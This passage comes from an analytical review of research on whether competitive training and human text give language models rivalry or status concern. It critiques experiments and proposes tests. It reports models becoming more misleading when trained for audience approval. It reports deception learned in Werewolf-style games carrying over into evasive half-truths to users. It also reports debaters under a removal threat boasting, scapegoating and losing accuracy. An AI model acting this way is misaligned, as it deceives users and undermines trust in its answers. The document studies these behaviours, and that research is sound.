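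They also list "excessive concern for honor or status" as a separate risk, but don't discuss how it would arise. Spite and concern for status can lead to different choices. An agent that enjoys a rival's losses will harm it even in secret, while one that wants status needs other agents to recognise its rank.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes the argument that an AI might want to dominate others even though natural selection did not produce it, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. That would explain why an agent seeks power, but not why it would care about rank. Selecting agents by relative score is a more specific reason to expect rivalry.

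### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over audiences. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two statements for the same election candidate, or two social media posts about the same news story. Another language model played 20 readers with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the majority's choice. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

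The table gives the percentage of messages that a separate language model judged harmful before and after training with text feedback.

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
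| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest relative rise, 189 per cent, was from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49. The trained models also won slightly more often. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, almost exactly the same share as the simulated readers.

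The experiment shows that competing for approval can make a model less honest, but it is weak evidence about rank. Both messages came from the same model, and neither could damage the other. The most likely explanation is that readers preferred some exaggerated messages and the model learned to write more of them. It might have learned the same thing if readers had rated each message separately.

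Harm and success were also only weakly linked. When the researchers trained Qwen only on the winning sales pitches, misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, but the trained model beat the original only 50.08 per cent of the time. Further training of any kind may have made the model less accurate. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase came from choosing winners.

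### Rewards that depend on other agents

Experiments with several learning agents rarely compare rewarding absolute performance with rewarding rank directly, and most vary something similar instead. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) let agents attack one another in a survival game. The agents kept further apart and achieved less, but the change gave them new ways to do harm without rewarding them for finishing ahead of others.

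A developer can explicitly reward an adversary for harming another agent, to train that agent to withstand bad partners. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example in which the adversary picks an action that makes its partner lose a point whatever the partner does. The adversary acts against its own interest in the original game, and the partner cannot learn a good response. This shows, as expected, that agents can learn to be spiteful when they are rewarded for another's loss.

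Other comparisons with a partner can reduce rivalry. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes agents that lose reward when others get more or less than they do, so they have no reason to want a lead. In *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2019) reduced an agent's subjective reward when its partner received more, and found that this helped the two coordinate.

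The measure of success also matters, because total output does not show how the poorest agent fares. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studied a game called Clean Up, in which agents gather apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Agents whose social preferences used others' actual rewards produced the most in total but left the poorest agent with nothing. When agents had to use their own rewards as a reference instead, the poorest received about 83. Neither method rewarded agents for rank.

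### What carries over from competitive games

A study by He and colleagues came closest to testing whether competition in training changes behaviour elsewhere. They trained language models on three hidden-role games, including Werewolves, in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. The models first imitated moves from games that stronger models had won, then learned from their own wins and losses. The main model's win rate in these games rose from 33 per cent to 57 per cent after imitation and 81 per cent after learning from its own results. In three similar games it had not trained on, its win rate rose from 39 per cent to 40 per cent and then 54 per cent.

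Training also changed how the model deceived. After longer training, players with a hidden role accused someone they knew to be innocent in 40 per cent of their speeches, up from 22 per cent after imitation, but they told fewer outright lies, which other players could disprove.

The researchers then put the model in conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Between the imitation stage and the end of training, outright falsehoods fell from 47 to 31 per cent of conversations, while evasions and half-truths rose from 27 to 45 per cent. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly. The model seems to have carried over a way of deceiving from a competitive game, rather than a desire to outrank anyone. In the game, the villagers also learned to cooperate within their team, voting unanimously in 64 per cent of rounds, up from 35 per cent.

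Much competitive training seems to teach only useful skills. Liu and colleagues found that self-play raised one model's average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, while imitating 25,000 expert games raised it to 39.7. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), models that competed on mathematics problems improved by 18 and 33 percentage points on two programming tests. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports that self-play on a mixture of cooperative and competitive games made language models better at working in groups of agents.

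These results count against the idea that competition in training generally makes models worse partners. They are weaker evidence about a status motive, because a mathematics test has no rival to outrank. No known result shows that self-play leaves an agent with a preference for rank in cooperative tasks, but hardly anyone has tested for this.

Poor cooperation after competitive training would not be enough to show such a preference, because agents can also fail to cooperate through lack of skill. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents that learn a cooperative game by self-play often develop rigid habits and struggle with unfamiliar partners. Exploiting a partner is not enough either, because *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models can learn to exploit others when their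 training rewards only their own gains.

### A test for carry-over

A better test would train identical copies of one model on the same game against the same opponents. Half would receive their own points as a reward, and half their own points minus their opponent's. The game must allow both players to gain, because in a zero-sum game a player that maximises its own points also maximises its lead, so both rewards would train the same behaviour.

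The researcher would then give both groups unrelated tasks with no ranking and no reward for beating anyone. In one task, the agent chooses between 10 points for each side and a split that gives it 9 and its partner 7. With the split, the agent loses 1 point and its partner loses 3, so only an agent with θ above one-third should choose it. The agent would choose in secret and never meet the partner again, so it would have no reason to build a reputation for resolve. To check that the agent understood the task, the researcher would also have it choose between 10 points and 9 with no partner.

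If the copies trained on their lead gave up points more often than the others, that would show carry-over. Two further choices would help to show what they valued:

| Choice | First option (agent, partner) | Second option (agent, partner) | Who would take the second option? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already ahead | 10, 6 | 9, 3 | An agent that wants a larger lead |
| Currently behind | 10, 11 | 9, 8 | An agent that wants a larger lead, or one that wants to come first |

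An agent that took the second option only when it was behind would care more about rank than about the size of its lead. To test for concern about status, the researcher could repeat the choices while letting other agents see the final ranking. If the agent gave up points only when others could see the ranking, it would seem to care about recognition.

The test would need many training runs. When He and colleagues repeated their main run, the new model won 38 per cent of the unfamiliar games after the same amount of training, compared with 54 per cent the first time. The test would also need more than one learning algorithm, because *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) found that the best-performing algorithm can depend on how much agents share in one another's rewards.

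## Whether language models respond to rank and status

A language model might acquire a concern for rank without any competitive training, because it learns from text by people who care about rank. Three kinds of behaviour could look like evidence of such a concern. The model may defer to a partner of higher status. It may prefer to be ahead, and give up something to finish above a rival. Or it may fight for rank, accepting a loss to damage or resist a rival.

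A clerk may defer to her manager's opinion because of the manager's status without wanting to become a manager herself. Experiments on language models have mostly tested this kind of deference and the preference for being ahead of others, whereas the status explanation of war requires agents that fight for rank.

### Giving way to a "senior expert"

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, adapts a 1972 experiment by the sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch. The sociologists had pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel judge whether a rectangle contained more black or more white, and led some to believe that their partner was an officer. The partner's supposed rank affected how often people deferred, although rank is irrelevant to the task.

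In Barkett's version, two language models each read the same film review and rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1. Each then received a description of its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's. He ran about 500 trials in each of six conditions, using GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

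| First model | Second model | First deferred | Second deferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-4.1-nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal | GPT-4.1-nano, equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-3.5-turbo, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, junior | GPT-3.5-turbo, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal | GPT-3.5-turbo, equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
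| GPT-4.1-nano, no label | GPT-3.5-turbo, no label | 75.8% | 75.4% |

The status labels made a large difference when the models were identical, but when they were unequal, calling the weaker one senior changed almost nothing. Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh status, and suggests that the models implicitly detect which of them is more capable.

The figures don't support that conclusion very well. If capability decided who deferred, GPT-4.1-nano should have deferred less than GPT-3.5-turbo when the labels were equal or absent, but both deferred about three-quarters of the time. The introductions also didn't name the partner's model, so without labels, a model's only evidence of its partner's ability was a single number.

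A simpler explanation is that two different models probably disagree more often than two copies of one model, and a model can move towards its partner only when they disagree. Suppose every model moves in 78 per cent of disagreements, whoever its partner is. If copies disagree in 55 per cent of trials and different models in 97 per cent, models will defer to copies in about 43 per cent of all trials and to different models in about 76 per cent. Those rates are close to Barkett's results for equal labels, and capability plays no part in the calculation. He could check this explanation by counting only the trials in which the two ratings differed.

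The reversed labels may also have failed for ordinary reasons. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74 to 78 per cent of trials under every label, so it may have ignored the labels. GPT-4.1-nano already deferred in 76 per cent of trials with an equal label, which left little room for a junior label to raise the rate. A senior label did lower the rate, which had plenty of room to fall.

Even the clear result between identical models doesn't separate the effect of status from that of expertise. The senior label described expertise in the task itself, unlike military rank in the 1972 experiment, and a rater with no interest in status would sensibly give more weight to an expert.

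The size of the effect also depended on the prompts' wording. In a pilot that described only credentials and expertise, the gap between the partners was 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. It reached 35 points once the prompts assigned a leader and a trainee and specified whose judgement took precedence. Barkett reasonably infers that the models responded mainly to instructions about whom to follow. Barkett still warns of "status-seeking behavior", but the models could not seek status because nothing they did could change their rank.

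### Choosing a lead over points

Models can show a preference for being ahead when they choose payoffs for themselves and somebody else. In *neuralFOMO*, Pungalia, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) gave eight models such choices. Each model first picked one of four options. The researchers then told it that it was ahead of or behind a peer, by a small or a large margin, and let it change its choice. Finally, they told it which option the peer had picked and let it change again. The researchers invented the peer's moves and ran 896 conversations for each of three sets of options.

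The menus below give the model's own points first, then the peer's, with the model's lead in brackets.

| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 9 (−4) |
| B | 4, 2 (+2) | 4, 1 (+3) | 4, 1 (+3) |
| C | 1, −1 (+2) | 2, −2 (+4) | 1, −2 (+3) |
| D | −3, −5 (+2) | −1, −6 (+5) | −3, −4 (+1) |

The menus' names don't match the numbers in them. In the "constant gap" menu, option A puts the peer ahead, while the other options put the model ahead. As printed, the "increasing gap" menu gives the model a larger lead as its own points fall, so wanting points conflicts with wanting a lead. The two motives also conflict in the paper's own example of a model that gives up points "to widen the gap", but the paper describes the menu as one in which more points also bring a larger lead. In the "decreasing gap" menu, option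 B gives the model both more points and a larger lead than option D, although the menu is supposed to force a choice between the two.

The choices still put bounds on θ, the relative-payoff weight used earlier, if we assume that a model values its own points minus θ times its peer's. Option A is best on all three menus only if θ is below about 0.13. Option B is best on all three if θ is between 0.2 and about 0.67. On the "increasing gap" menu, D becomes best when θ exceeds 0.75. On the "decreasing gap" menu, D is best only when θ exceeds 2, meaning the model would be willing to give up more than two points to reduce its peer's total by one.

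| Model | Choices that the paper describes |
| --- | --- |
| Grok-3-mini | A throughout the "decreasing gap" menu |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | B on all three menus |
| DeepSeek-V3 | B throughout the first two menus |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Consistently B on the first two menus |
| GPT-5-mini | B at first, C when behind, then B again on the "constant gap" menu |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Varied with the peer and the situation |
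| Llama 4 Maverick | B, then C when behind, then D on the last two menus |
| Qwen3-30B | A, then C after the peer's move, in one "constant gap" conversation |

Grok-3-mini showed no interest in a lead. The models that chose B behaved as though they wanted one, since choosing B meant giving up one point to turn a deficit into a lead. GPT-5-mini gave this reason, saying that option A would leave it "worse off comparatively". But one point is little to give up, and B also looks like a moderate compromise between extremes. Claude defended B as an option from which both models gained.

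Llama 4 Maverick is the best candidate for a model that will give up many points to beat a rival. On the "increasing gap" menu, it moved from B to D, giving up five points to increase its lead by two. But it made the same move on the "decreasing gap" menu, where D reduced its lead from three points to one. On the "constant gap" menu, it switched to A when it was behind, which put the peer further ahead. No single value of θ explains all three moves, so poor arithmetic may explain some of them.

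The paper's descriptions of the models are less reliable than the choices it reports. On the "constant gap" menu, Pungalia and colleagues report that Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek all consistently chose B, yet they call Mistral "cooperative" and the other two "rigid competitors". Their "self-first" score is meant to measure how much a model puts its own points first, but it rises as a model gives up more of its own points. The abstract says Claude pulled its peer down "to equalize outcomes", but option B put Claude ahead.

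The models' self-descriptions are no better as evidence. In another part of the study, the models imagined an office colleague receiving undeserved credit, higher pay or a promotion, and rated their own envy. Grok-3-mini rated its envy at 0.71 on average, on a scale up to 1, although it had ignored its peer's score when choosing points. Llama 4 Maverick appeared the most collaborative, although it had done the most to lower its peer's score. The instructions told the models to be "authentic, not corporate", which encourages them to write like a resentful employee.

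The points game's prompt also encouraged competition. It described an evaluation of language models with scores out of 100, so a model told it was behind could reasonably treat catching up as the task. The researchers also mentioned rank every time they asked a model to reconsider, so some models may have switched only because they were asked again. Researchers could test this by giving a control group the same request without saying who was ahead.

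### Debating to avoid removal

In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4) proposed answers to a shared task over several rounds, and each saw the others' earlier proposals. In the competitive version, the prompt explicitly described a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser "will be removed from the platform".

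Another language model scored the debaters for flattery, inflammatory language, puffery (exaggerated praise of their own work) and personal attacks. The over-competition score below combines these ratings, and a higher score means more competitive behavior.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Competition prompt | Competition prompt and fair judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult search questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
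| | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Open research questions | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| | Factual accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| | Factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Boasting was the most common behavior under the competition prompt, followed by inflammatory language and then personal attacks. Without the prompt, the models only boasted a little. The increase was largest where no answer was clearly correct and a debater could therefore gain more from impressing whoever decided the winner.

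This is good evidence that models will compete when told to, but weak evidence of a concern for rank. The prompt combined coming first with receiving benefits and avoiding removal, so a model that cared only about staying on the platform could have behaved the same way. The prompt also made winning depend on an evaluator adopting the model's proposal, which gave the model a reason to advertise.

The models followed their instructions imperfectly, though. The same prompt told them to put completing the task first, yet their factual accuracy fell sharply on both open-ended tasks. Either they treated boasting as part of the task, or the contest distracted them. In the persuasion debates, answers drifted off topic in 80.7 per cent of cases under competition, against 14.7 per cent without it.

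The debaters' behaviour depended on the judge. A fair judge, which commented on the quality of each proposal, reduced over-competition on every task, though accuracy on the search questions fell to 0.10. A biased judge, which favoured certain debaters whatever they wrote, drew more flattery. These shifts make sense if the models adapt to whatever seems likely to win. The judge's criteria should have mattered less if the models were driven by a fixed desire to outrank others.

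The debaters came closest to fighting for rank when they voted on whose proposal was worst. Voting reduced over-competition overall, but as the rounds and eliminations continued, the models' votes contained more aggression and scapegoating, in which a model criticises an opponent to protect itself. A vote could help remove a rival, so these attacks were more than boasting. But the rules still required models to judge one another and put the loser at risk of removal.

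Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 boasted the most, and Claude Opus 4 used the most inflammatory language. In a larger group of ten models, ChatGPT-4o was among the least competitive. In questionnaires after the debates, Claude Opus 4 offered to give up its victory in 19 per cent of cases, while the other three never did.

Competition does not always make agents hostile. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which competing agents began to cooperate without being told to. In one simulated society it describes, agents started as zero-sum rivals and gradually formed a social contract.

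### Is the behaviour inherited from human text?

Barkett suggests that models may reproduce status hierarchies because human text is full of them. This is plausible, since models seem to pick up other human habits. Zhang and colleagues report research that found that language models, like people, show strong hostility towards political opponents. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) examined escalation of commitment, which Barkett's thesis lists among the human-like behaviours that researchers have identified in language models.

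Escalation need not involve rank. A model might continue a failing project because its training text contains many arguments against wasting money already spent. Renshon's experiment threatened people's status before measuring how much they spent on a losing war. A comparable test for models would vary the threat to rank while keeping the project's losses the same.

The claim that language models inherit status-seeking from human text has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that models learn from text how juniors, braggarts and jealous colleagues behave. This is almost certainly true, because models could not imitate such people without having read about them. The strong version is that models also acquire a preference for rank that affects their choices when nobody has asked them to compete. The evidence for this is thin, and much of it also fits three other explanations.

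The models' tendency to follow instructions explains why the gap between Barkett's partners grew from 6 to 35 points when the prompt specified whose judgement came first. It also explains why the models competed little in the debates without the competition prompt. It explains the results of the points game less well, because that prompt contained no instruction to beat the peer.

Role-play can explain part of that gap. A model given a story about a rival may continue it as a competitive character would, just as it might write a villain's speech. This would explain how Grok-3-mini could express envy in an imagined office yet ignore its peer's score in a game. But a model acting as an agent could do the same harm whether it was playing a character or had a lasting preference.

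Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, could also produce or suppress these behaviours. Barkett notes that OpenAI trains its models on human feedback to be helpful, which may make them especially responsive to stated authority. Ma and colleagues attribute the differences between debaters to both pre-training and later alignment training, but their experiments do not separate the two. Models from different developers are pre-trained on broadly similar text, so large differences in their behaviour suggest that the text is not the only influence. But developers also choose different data and build models of different sizes, so comparing their models cannot identify post-training as the cause.

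The models were probably trained on accounts of the 1972 experiment and many others like it, so they may also be reproducing a known result. Barkett thinks this is probably not the whole explanation, because the labels affected the models in his experiment differently than they affect people. He proposes training models on text that excludes the social psychology literature and testing whether they still respond to status.

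### Tests that would separate the explanations

Several tests would be cheaper than retraining a model on filtered text.

| Test | Result that would favour inheritance | Result that would favour another explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the same choices to a base model and its post-trained version | Both give up points for a lead | Only the post-trained version does |
| Replace "senior" and "junior" with neutral labels | The model still gives way to the higher rank | It gives way only to expertise or stated authority |
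| Show a ranking without telling the model to win | The ranking alone changes its choices | Only the instruction to win changes them |
| Remove the story about rivals and offices | The preference remains | The preference disappears, as role-play would predict |

A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had post-training. It may not follow instructions, so the researcher would have to write the choice as an unfinished record and measure how likely the model was to continue with each option. Even a much higher probability for the lead would show only how the model predicts people in such records would choose. Comparing the base model with its post-trained version is still useful if the researcher gives both exactly the same record, because they share the same original training text.

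For the test of neutral labels, the researcher could invent two ranks, "teb" and "lorn", and show the model records in which everyone defers to tebs even though tebs and lorns are equally accurate. If a lorn still moved towards a teb's rating more often than towards another lorn's, expertise could not be the reason. The analysis should include only trials in which the two ratings differed, to avoid the problem in Barkett's design.

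To test whether language models respond to rank without being told to win, a researcher could offer each model a choice between 5 points with 7 for a peer and 4 points with 2 for the peer. The researcher would show a ranking to some models but not others, and tell half of each group to finish first. Suppose 30 per cent of the models with neither the ranking nor the instruction take the 4 points. If the ranking alone raises that share to 60 per cent, the models respond to rank without being told to. If the share rises only among models told to finish first, they are following the instruction.

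None of this would test whether a model fights for rank. Such a test would have to let the model give up resources to sabotage a peer, as the French students did when they paid to lower their partners' scores. For example, an agent with a limited budget for its own task could be allowed to spend part of it on lowering a peer's published score, in a setting where the score earned nothing and the two would never meet again. If the agent spent more when the ranking was visible than when it was hidden, its behaviour would be much closer to what the status explanation of war describes.

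These experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for later ones. The experiments also took place in artificial settings, and the real events Barkett cites as parallels, such as trading algorithms that caused a sudden market crash, did not involve agents seeking rank. To attribute an incident between deployed agents to rank-seeking, investigators would need records showing that an agent sacrificed part of its own task to push a peer down the ranking. They would also need to rerun the episode with the ranking hidden to see whether the agent still acted the same way.
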